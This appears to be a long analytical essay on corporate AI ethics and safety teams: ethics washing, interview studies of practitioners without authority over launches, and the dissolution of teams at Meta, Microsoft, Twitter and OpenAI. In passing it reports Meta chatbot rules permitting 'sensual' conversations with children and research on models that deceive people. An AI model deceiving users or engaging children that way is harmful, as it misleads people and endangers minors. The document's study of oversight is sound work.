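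Both studies could be right, because Bamberger and Mulligan mostly asked officers what they were trying to do, while Waldman asked engineers what privacy work had reached them. An engineer may also have used settings or tools that a privacy team designed without ever meeting the team. Waldman's results don't show how common the problem is, and he calls them preliminary and partial. His later and much larger study, *Industry Unbound*, relies on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation.

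In one of the 2018 findings, companies that had faced strong action by regulators were better at making privacy part of design. This limits the reassurance view, because a privacy post can do more than reassure when somebody outside has the power to check and punish the company. The staff's motives seem to matter less. *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*, based on 27 interviews in the United States, reports that ethical motives help draw people into the field, where they struggle with misaligned incentives. Both the reassurance view and the view that results depend on authority predict this struggle.

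### Ethics in place of regulation

A company gains more from public trust if that trust also delays legislation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that technology ethics had become an "easy" alternative to legislation for politicians who agreed that something must be done but not on what. It also gave companies' existing self-regulation a more serious purpose. He describes a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government. From Wagner's account, she seems to have believed what she said.

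Governments can also substitute ethics guidelines for law. In 2018 the European Commission planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission did not just call for companies to respect the Charter. People would have no legal recourse if a company ignored the guidelines, and the Commission threatened stricter rules without explaining what would trigger them. He concludes that the Commission would probably act only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

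The outcome was less bleak than Wagner feared. The Commission proposed a binding AI law in 2021, two years after the guidelines appeared, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Critics can reply that Europe lost several years, while defenders can argue that legislators needed a first draft to debate. Nobody knows how soon a law would have come without the guidelines. The claim that ethics work delays regulation is therefore the weakest part of the reassurance view. Companies plainly want to avoid regulation, but it's hard to show that an ethics team has ever postponed any.

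### Google's external council

Critics of corporate ethics often cite the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise it on difficult questions about AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the council as a response to growing concern among employees and the public about Google's work for the US military. The council was to meet four times that year. It could not stop a product, and Google did not promise to follow its advice.

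One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Some Google employees objected to her record on transgender rights and immigration. On 1 April they published an open letter demanding her removal, which more than 2,000 colleagues eventually signed. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before the council had met, Google dissolved it and said it was going "back to the drawing board".

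The public argument was mostly about who sat on the council and much less about what it would be able to do. If such bodies mainly reassure outsiders, outsiders would be expected to judge them this way. Closing one would also be expected to have no effect on any product, as happened here, but the same would be true of any committee closed after nine days, including one that might have become useful.

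The council also failed to reassure anybody. It brought Google worse publicity than having no council would have, and the anger came mostly from Google's own staff. A visible appointment can therefore hurt a company's reputation, because it gives critics something specific to attack.

### Who pays the outside experts

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argue that technology companies also have influence in universities, where someone who distrusts a company's own ethics staff might turn instead. They compare these companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a council to fund independent research, and the council paid for a good deal of sound science, most of it unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry then used the funding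 as proof of its responsibility. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla examined the financial ties between large technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 33 of these, and 19 (58 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. The figure rose to 32 (97 per cent) when they also counted past employment and funding for graduate study.

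These percentages leave out the 16 professors whose funding was unknown. If none of them had any link to a technology company, the figures would fall from 58 and 97 per cent to 39 and 65 per cent. The 97 per cent also includes people whose only connection was an internship years earlier. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists for grants, since 48 of the 83 professors working on any aspect of AI whose funding was known had received direct funding, which is also 58 per cent.

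The figures also don't show that anyone changed a conclusion for money. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academics, because it took lawsuits to expose the tobacco companies' internal documents and technology companies had faced no comparable litigation. They argue that influence doesn't require intention. A professor who needs a grant has a reason to choose questions the funder likes, and companies tend to fund people who share their idea of what ethics is. Google has accepted this reasoning when it suited the company, dismissing a campaign group's critical research because the group was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

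If they are right, the problem goes beyond misleading job titles, because some of the experts who might correct the public's impression of a company also depend on its money.

### What an appointment should tell an outsider

An example with invented numbers shows how much an outsider should learn from a safety appointment. In this example, a company is *sincere* if it would give up some profit when its safety leader gave a good reason. Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies and 300 are sincere. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should then put the chance that it is sincere at 30 per cent.

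Suppose also that 90 per cent of the sincere companies appoint a safety leader, and so do 70 per cent of the insincere ones, since the post requires little sacrifice and looks good. Giving away blocking authority is a large sacrifice, so suppose that half of the sincere companies do it but only 5 per cent of the insincere ones.

| What the company does | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Chance that it is sincere |
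|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints a safety leader | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| Appoints nobody | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| Grants blocking authority | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| Does not grant it | 150 | 665 | 18% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule by dividing the number of sincere companies in each row by the row's total. For the first row, this is 270 divided by 760. The appointment raises the outsider's estimate only from 30 to 36 per cent because sincere companies are barely more likely than insincere ones to make one. Granting blocking authority raises the estimate to 81 per cent because sincere companies are ten times as likely to do it. An outsider who concludes from the appointment that the company is probably sincere has made a mistake, even if everything in the press release is true.

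In the second row, having no safety leader lowers the estimate from 30 to 12.5 per cent, a much larger change than appointing one produces. An insincere company may therefore create the post mainly to avoid standing out.

These estimates depend on how many insincere companies adopt the practice. If only 20 per cent of them appointed a safety leader, as might happen when such posts were new, an appointment would raise the estimate to 66 per cent. Outsiders can infer less from an appointment as more companies copy the practice. Blocking authority could also become less informative. Once investors and regulators look for it, insincere companies have a reason to grant it on paper and make sure that nobody uses it. If 30 per cent of them did so, the estimate for companies that grant blocking authority would drop from 81 per cent to 42 per cent.

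In the example, half of the sincere companies withhold blocking authority, so a company that withholds it may still mean well. The calculation also covers only what the appointment shows about the company's motives at the time of hiring, so it cannot rule out that a capable leader might change an insincere company later, as defenders of insiders hope.

### What would count against the view

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise, but warns that condemning it has led to "ethics bashing", treating ethics and moral philosophy as trivial. Critics come to equate ethics with company devices such as boards and self-regulation schemes, and dismiss the subject when these disappoint them. That is a mistake, because the complaint that Google's council was a sham is itself an ethical argument. It is also unfair to staff who are trying to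 reason about what their company should do. Wagner avoids this mistake because he regards law and ethics as working side by side, and Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, look for ways the two can support each other.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a gap between what a company says about its social responsibility and what it does can be useful. Haack and Schoeneborn's point that public commitments can later bind managers also supports this view. If the public punishes every such gap as hypocrisy, companies may learn to promise only what they already do.

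A company's public promises are a good reason not to dismiss its new ethics team, but they constrain the company only if someone can tell when it has broken them and penalize it. Google's employees could do both in 2019, because the members of its AI ethics council were publicly named and the company needed its engineers. But few outsiders would learn that a product team had ignored a safety review. A company can also withdraw a promise. In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2025 it removed the pledge from its published principles.

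The most serious objection to the reassurance view is that nothing could refute it. If a company closes its ethics team, proponents can say it no longer needed the façade, and if the team doubles in size, they can say the façade has become more valuable. People who argue this way have stopped learning from events. To make the view worth testing, they have to name something they do not expect to happen.

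Wagner offers a partial answer with six minimum criteria for separating serious ("thick") ethical commitments from thin ones:

- The company involves everyone affected, early and regularly.
- Independent outsiders have a way to oversee it.
- It makes clear how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify its choice of them.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
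- It explains how its commitments relate to the law, including what happens when the two conflict.

A company that met all six criteria would be much harder to accuse of washing. But Edelman's research shows that employers can satisfy a checklist like this one without changing much in practice. Dobbin gives another example from after the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms around 2000. Congress passed a law against such fraud, and corporations responded with ethics codes that consultants had written from the same weak template.

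It is safer to judge companies by what they do when outsiders can't see it or when it costs them money. A company that wanted only to reassure outsiders would spend on work they can see, so a large safety effort that it never advertises counts against the view. So does a decision to drop a profitable product because a safety leader objected, if no scandal or regulator was pressing the company to do so. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that companies are silent about products they decided not to launch. This is also some evidence against the view, because a company seeking trust should want to publicize those decisions, though it may have other reasons to keep quiet, such as its lawyers' advice or a wish not to alarm customers about the products it did launch.

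Microsoft's security effort after 2002 doesn't fit the view, because the company's programmers spent weeks on it. The findings on sustainability officers are a milder exception. These cases refute the claim that such roles *only* reassure outsiders, but it's still possible that most of the roles mainly do that, and nobody has counted how many do.

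## The view that results depend on authority over products

People who hold the third view accept that capable insiders sometimes get products changed, and that companies sometimes gain public trust from advisers they ignore. They think the outcome depends mostly on whether the safety or ethics leader can hold back a launch or has only a right to be heard.

The evidence comes mainly from interviews with the staff who do the work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is one such study, and Metcalf and colleagues, Ali and colleagues, and Ahlawat and colleagues carried out others.

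### Who the researchers interviewed

| Study | People interviewed | Where they worked | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | companies with over 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California | published in 2019 |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 19 organisations; 21 of the 26 people lived in the US | late 2019 |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | published in 2023, with fieldwork in 2022 |
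| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | 8 companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees | February to July 2023 |

That makes 94 interviews, but possibly fewer than 94 people, since the field is small and one person could have spoken to two teams. The researchers mostly found people through LinkedIn, their own contacts and one another's recommendations, and none drew a random sample.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 participants, and those who declined often cited a non-disclosure agreement or advice from their company's lawyers. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. The people under the tightest agreements may have had the worst experiences, but contented employees may have seen no reason to talk to a researcher about obstacles.

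The interviewees were also describing recommendations of their own that product teams had rejected, so they were not neutral judges of whether those recommendations deserved to succeed. Ali and colleagues made some effort to hear other views. Four of their 25 interviewees worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One, a director at a large company, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

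One of the four researchers on that study worked for Google, and the team behind the 2020 study came from the consultancy Accenture, the music service Spotify and the non-profit Partnership on AI. This is a fairly minor worry, because an employer's influence would presumably make the findings more favorable to the industry, and they are unfavorable. A bigger problem is that the studies aren't independent of one another. The later teams had read the earlier papers, and two of them used the same sociological theory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

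All four mainly concern present harms, such as discrimination. Applying their conclusions to teams that test AI models for catastrophic risks is an extrapolation, though both kinds of team may face similar launch dates and managers.

### Three beliefs that absorb ethics

Someone who can't give orders has to persuade, so it matters what their coworkers already believe. Metcalf and colleagues describe three beliefs common in Silicon Valley, which they call meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. They worry that companies will fit ethics into these beliefs and carry on much as before.

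Meritocracy here means the belief that success proves ability, and that people who are good at one thing will be good at others. On this view, if a company has hired the best engineers, they seem the right people to judge the ethics of what they build. Some interviewees described engineers as best placed to say whether a possible harm was realistic, which leaves engineers free to dismiss it. The belief favours remedies that rely on individual judgement, such as ethics training and codes of conduct. These let the company blame an individual when something goes wrong.

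Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes. A senior management consultant told the researchers that AI causes trouble when a company fails to curate its data and check it for bias. A company that thinks like this will want a checklist or a piece of software, and a team that has completed the checklist may consider the matter closed. But some objections have no technical fix. Even if engineers made a face-recognition system equally accurate for everyone, people might still not want the police to use it.

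Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market will reward the best products. In practice, it means an ethics measure has to pay for itself, or at least cost nothing. One executive said a company that observed "rules that kind of don't even exist" would be at a disadvantage. Another interviewee defended ethics by saying that it never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

Metcalf and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show where this could lead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and, in doing so, came to accept one warning sign after another. NASA at least knew which losses it would not tolerate, such as a death, while technology companies in 2019 had no formal limit of that sort. Some AI developers have since published guidelines for releasing their models, so this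 part of the comparison now fits less well.

The three beliefs are an interpretation, and not every interviewee shared them. One engineer said that the industry claims to be a meritocracy and isn't. But the beliefs help to explain why even a persuasive leader needs authority. Without it, she can win only arguments that are compatible with her colleagues' beliefs. A veto would remove that limit, provided she doesn't hold the same beliefs herself.

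### Deadlines, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues heard that most product teams were friendly, and one interviewee said that everybody was happy to help. The trouble came from how the companies organised their work.

Senior managers set a product's launch date, often with investors' expectations in mind, and the product manager has to find enough people and hours to meet it. Acting on an ethics recommendation usually takes some of those hours. Sam (the names in the study are pseudonyms) found the teams at her former company open to her suggestions, but they would tell her that they had no time and had to get to launch, so a product could go out unchanged even if nobody disagreed with her.

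In a harsher case, an applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that the scientist's team had come in three months before an important launch to reduce the product's harms and received the message, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Deadlines also affect which remedies a team will accept. Product teams plan in periods of two weeks to three months, but ethics work such as collecting new data can take much longer, so teams can postpone it every quarter without ever rejecting it. When they act late, they tend to choose a quick patch. One company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations of its main new products, and the list broke some of its other systems.

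Companies judge their teams by numbers called metrics, and many rank one, the North Star metric, above the rest. It might be revenue or the number of monthly users. Employees' promotions depend on what they contribute to it, so a month spent on a fairness problem can look wasted.

James, a doctoral student, interned at a large company that made its money by keeping users engaged. He assessed whether the company should add some friction to its AI products to make them more responsible. To convince anyone, he would have had to show that the company would lose more money without the change than with it, while nobody had to show that the existing product did no harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it, so the company continued to favour engagement.

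Ethics staff who offer their own metric may have no standard for what score is good enough. One interviewee would recommend software that compares how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers would ask him whether they had to reach 80 per cent or 85, and there was often no law or agreed standard to go by. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named the lack of suitable metrics as one of their biggest challenges. Those in product teams often had to measure their work by clicks or new users, even when these had little to do with it.

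A good metric doesn't guarantee action either. By 2023, one ethics team had managed to add a fairness measure to the system its company used to test new versions of a product. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a member of the team told Ahlawat and colleagues. Their interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem is much more likely to interfere with someone's goals than measuring it is.

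The third barrier, reorganisation, does the most damage to people who rely on persuasion, because they depend on knowing the right colleagues. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. An applied researcher in the 2023 interviews said that their team relied on "essentially folk knowledge" to learn which models to examine. Much of this knowledge becomes useless when a company rearranges its teams. Technology companies reorganise often, partly because they treat their own structure like their software, as something to adjust and test continually. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects other people had already tried.

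Layoffs have the same effect. After a senior ethics employee at one company was laid off, someone else continued part of the work as a volunteer. Volunteers were already common in late 2019, when 11 of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did this work on top of their official jobs. In several cases, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

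A formal requirement that every product pass a review is less fragile than a working relationship, because a new product manager inherits the requirement along with the product. A leader's influence is therefore likely to last longer when it depends on authority rather than talent, although a reorganisation can also abolish a requirement.

### Minimum viable ethics

Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team. She learns the team's jargon and tells them she has come to help them make a better product, because she thinks everyone can support that.

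Ahlawat and colleagues found the same tactic in their interviews and looked at what it leaves out. Their phrase "minimum viable ethics" adapts "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release. Three arguments worked for ethics staff who lacked authority over products.

The law was the most effective source of authority. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had teams documenting their models, or making their advertising systems fairer, because of existing or expected legislation.

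Appeals to product quality worked when the ethics team and the product manager wanted the same thing. Businesses don't want to buy a chatbot that invents facts or insults their customers, so the two can agree to fix these faults.

Ethics staff can also use a crisis to make their case. During an election or public unrest, companies worry more about bad publicity and give ethics staff unusual freedom. The freedom is temporary, but some of the results last. During such periods, one engineer's team developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project.

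Suppose a translation app unlawfully keeps recordings of its users' voices, often mistranslates restaurant menus, and turns ordinary sentences in a minority dialect into insults. The company's lawyers will insist on deleting the recordings. The product manager will want the menu translations fixed because tourists notice the errors. But the dialect has few speakers, no law mentions it, and better training data would cost money, so the company will probably not fix the insults until a newspaper reports them.

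In one real case, an engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main goals. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a change made if it would significantly hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term.

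These arguments can also produce the wrong remedy. A company can lower its risk of embarrassment by blocking any output that contains certain words for groups of people, but then those groups disappear from the product. Another interviewee's team had worked on making AI systems easier for users to understand, but then moved to legal compliance. This person thought the team's work was now right for the business and the regulators but "not for the people" who would use the products.

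It isn't obvious, though, that ethics staff should have the last word. The scientist who had heard that their findings didn't matter still thought product managers should decide, because the managers also had to consider the benefit to users and the cost. Several others saw their role as providing information rather than making decisions. They have a point, because an ethics leader with a veto could keep a useful product from people who need it and would seldom be blamed. The authority view is about what gets products changed, so it can be correct even if some of the changes are mistakes.

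None of the four studies counted how often companies reject ethics advice. The nearest figure comes from a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite. Eighty per cent of these auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This does not show how often it happens, because an auditor who saw 19 out of 20 recommendations adopted would be counted in the 80 per cent along with one who saw none adopted.

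None of the studies measured how much harm was prevented. Interviewees could sometimes say whether a product had changed, but they often knew little about how the product team had reached its decision. They could not say how many people would have suffered if the team had decided differently.

### More formal procedures since 2023

The four studies are between three and seven years old, and ethics work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, the latest from August 2025. In the early studies, many interviewees had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often acting on their own initiative or responding to a public incident. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often describe regular tests, internal audits, compulsory checklists and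 oversight committees. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint about metrics. The 2019 picture of volunteers and lone enthusiasts is therefore partly out of date, at least at companies that let researchers study them.

Ahlawat and colleagues had already found some of this in 2023. At the more advanced companies, a product passed several checkpoints, and particular people had to approve each stage. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data.

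Procedures like these let ethics staff review products, but it is harder to tell whether they give staff any further power. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners worry documentation will become a compliance exercise. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two included controlled experiments, so the evidence of improvement is largely what practitioners say about their own employers. Five of the nine researchers behind the review work for Microsoft, which benefits if the industry appears to be improving, though they also discuss failures at length.

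More authority would not solve one of those failures. More than 120 of the studies found that even people with responsible AI duties often lacked the expertise for them. Some practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and defended the model with the ones they picked. A reviewer like that could approve a harmful product even with the power to veto it.

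Formal ethics teams may also make other employees less careful. In interviews for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers and generative AI, some managers, mostly at larger and more specialised organisations, said they had done nothing about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One of them, Peter, said that with so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch, he trusted that his colleagues had "already approved this". That trust does little damage if those colleagues can stop a product, but if they can only advise, each side may rely on the other and the product may launch without anyone taking responsibility for it.

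### Where the view expects lasting change

The authority view predicts lasting change where ethics staff review products early, where they can block them, or where the law imposes a duty on the company. The evidence for these three conditions varies in quality.

Objections are easier to accept when review happens early. Before engineers have trained a model, a change of plan may take only a few meetings, and Ali and colleagues heard from staff whose suggestions had shaped a product because the team consulted them at the design stage. Several interviewees mentioned problems that were best solved by not using AI in the feature at all, which a team might accept in the first week of a project but is unlikely to accept in the last. At a few companies, every product needed an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Most of the people who described this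 arrangement liked it, but they were a small minority of the sample.

The direct evidence for blocking authority is mostly opinion. At a machine-learning conference, Rakova and colleagues gave 13 groups of four to six people a description of an imaginary AI company and asked what would improve it. Several groups wanted a veto at many levels of the company, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They considered it essential that nobody could overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and the exercise shows what practitioners think they lack, not whether a veto works. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of risk officers at banks comes closer to a test, but it concerns another industry and can't fully separate the officers' influence from the banks' own caution.

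A legal duty gives product managers their own reason to listen to ethics staff. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation, especially with fines, would make senior managers take ethics seriously, though some feared the rules would be too uniform. Deng and colleagues describe less encouraging results from a small number of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

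Edelman's work on employment law would lead one to expect this, since a vague law lets companies decide what counts as compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that legislators set specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, with penalties for companies that don't meet them. The prediction about legal duties therefore needs to be narrower. A law should change products when it states what they have to achieve and somebody checks, but much less reliably when it requires only a procedure.

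The authority view can also become true by definition. If observers judge a leader's authority by whether she got her way, authority will explain every outcome. To test the view, they have to establish what powers she held before the dispute began. An advisory team that repeatedly won expensive changes without the help of a law or a crisis would then count against the view, as would a team with a real veto whose products turned out no different from anyone else's.

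Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company could record how often managers approve a product update even though it exceeds its limit for bias. Comparing that figure between teams with and without blocking authority would be a much better test than more interviews, but companies would have to collect it and let outsiders see it.

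## Whether the work continues when a team is dissolved

Companies that close a safety or ethics team nearly always say that its work will continue elsewhere. Sometimes the staff keep running the same tests, sitting closer to the engineers. In other cases they get new managers with other priorities, and a year later nobody is doing the old job. The announcements sound alike, so an outsider has to check whether the work continued after the team closed.

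### Eight closures

The table covers eight teams at four companies (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021). Facebook's civic integrity team worked against election misinformation, and the two later Meta teams looked for possible harms in new products and AI systems. At OpenAI, Superalignment's task was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work.

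| Team | Start | End | Length of life | Size | Company's stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, civic integrity | about 2016 | December 2020 | about 4 years | about 300 | to apply its election work to other subjects, such as health | a larger central integrity group |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | about 2018 | September 2022 | about 4 years | about two dozen | none in detail; Meta said it still held to the team's goals | other teams, with no guarantee of a job for everyone |
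| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | about 2020 | November 2022 | about 2 years | under 20 | company losses of over $4 million a day | nowhere, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | 2020 or earlier | March 2023 | about 3 years or more | about 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | to put more of the effort into product teams | product teams; a separate policy office stayed |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | November 2023 | about 4 years | not public | to bring staff closer to the main products | mostly the generative AI group |
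| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | not public | to spread the work across its research | other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | unclear | October 2024 | unclear | not public | its leader's departure | the chief economist and other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 | early 2026 | about 16 months | 7 | none in detail | other teams |

The dates marked "about" are rough, because a team gets more attention when it closes than when it is founded. Twitter seems to be the only company that made no arrangement for the work to continue. A week after Elon Musk bought the company, it dismissed all but one of the team's members.

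One of the eight teams, Mission Alignment, may not have been a safety team. Gizmodo treated it as the successor to Superalignment, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI as describing the team's subject as AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. If Platformer is right, closing the team removed people who explained the mission and had little effect on model testing.

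### The argument about embedding

Microsoft made the usual case for such a change in October 2022, when it cut its ethics and society team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* draws on a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the decision. He said the team was "evolving" and more of its energy would go into the groups that build the products. He also said Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He refused an employee's request to reconsider. He promised that the team was not going away, but Microsoft closed it five months later.

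Montgomery had commercial reasons for making this argument, but it is still reasonable. Someone who sits with the engineers can object at the first design meeting. That would ease two problems that Ali and colleagues and Waldman found: product teams ask for advice too late, and engineers rarely meet a specialist. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central team can become the place where a company files warnings without acting on them.

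Part of the case against embedding is that it weakens the specialist's position. An embedded reviewer usually has the same manager as the people whose launch she may want to delay, and that manager decides her pay and promotion. In a central team, her own boss can take up the dispute, and if the company ignores a warning, it is clear who gave it. After the team is dissolved, that may no longer be clear.

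Embedding also makes it harder to combine risks. Suppose a company won't release a model if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that it has a serious fault. Three embedded specialists examine it, one for biological misuse, one for hacking and one for loss of control. Each estimates a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in their own field, so all three approve the model. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27 per cent, which is over the company's limit. The specialists made no mistakes, but nobody had the job of combining their estimates. The risks may also make one another worse, since a model that is good at hacking is harder to contain.

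A company can embed specialists in its product teams and keep a strong centre as well. Microsoft's software security effort gave each product team an adviser but kept an independent central team for the final review. The leading firms that Bamberger and Mulligan studied placed privacy specialists in the business units under a senior officer who dealt with the board. Both are among the better-documented successes of insiders. A company that closes its central team and calls the result embedding has adopted only part of what these firms did.

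Microsoft removed its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company. According to former employees, product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The ethics and society team's job was to show them, and to write rules where there were none.

That team had little power before it closed. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' work so closely that its images were almost impossible to tell from the originals. The team proposed blocking artists' names as prompts and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. If the employees are right, the closure harmed Microsoft's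 customers less than it appears, because the company was already rejecting some of the team's main advice.

### What became of the work

Facebook's election work shows how hard it is to track people after a company disperses them. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that only about 60 people at Meta were still working mainly on elections, down from about 300 in 2020. Meta answered that hundreds of people in more than 40 teams were working on that year's US elections. Both could be true if 60 people worked on elections full-time and the rest spent only part of their time on them. Nobody outside the company could tell whether Meta was doing more election work than before or much less.

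A few weeks after Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team into product groups, the company released Purple Llama, a set of free tools for testing AI models and filtering their output, so some work of this kind clearly continued. In August 2025, however, Reuters published internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The old team might not have stopped this either, since Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy. But Meta approved the rules while it still had a review process and an ethicist, so having both is poor evidence that the team's work survived.

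Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. The figure doesn't show whether any of them did the work that the ethics and society team used to do.

Superalignment is the most useful case because OpenAI made the team a measurable promise. In July 2023 the company pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, to be used over four years. The team needed computing power to train and test models, so it mattered as much as a budget. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it that much and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI closed the team that month, ten months into the four years.

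The promise of 20 per cent was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company has since bought far more. If its total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would now be only 2 per cent of it. There appears to be no public figure for how much computing power OpenAI's safety research has used since the team closed, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the commitment survived.

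OpenAI continued the research after the team was dissolved, but without many of the team's people or any visible commitment of resources. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'* reported Jan Leike's criticism of the company when he left. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over Leike's work, then left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of advanced AI remained. In the reply that Fortune (2024) printed, OpenAI did not dispute his count, but said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The company has kept publishing in the field. In September 2025, for example, it and the outside evaluator Apollo Research described a way of training models to deceive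 people less often.

When OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, the departing leader, Miles Brundage, said that the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over the team's economic research. Brundage also wrote that he was helping to hand some projects to the Mission Alignment team, though Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the other staff would go. Sixteen months later OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment as well. Anyone tracing those projects now has to follow them through two closures, and the announcement of the second did not mention them.

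### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became its head of safety systems in 2024. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and was taking the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead.

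OpenAI executive Mark Chen argued for embedding, saying in a statement quoted by Engadget that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. Gizmodo's charitable reading is that the industry is immature and the right place for safety checks keeps changing. It found no direct evidence for the alternative, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

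The choice of Glaese counts in OpenAI's favour because her background is in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But one executive now answers for both research progress and safety, and she may settle conflicts between them herself. If separate executives held these responsibilities, the chief executive would be more likely to hear both sides, and a written record of the disagreement would be more likely to exist.

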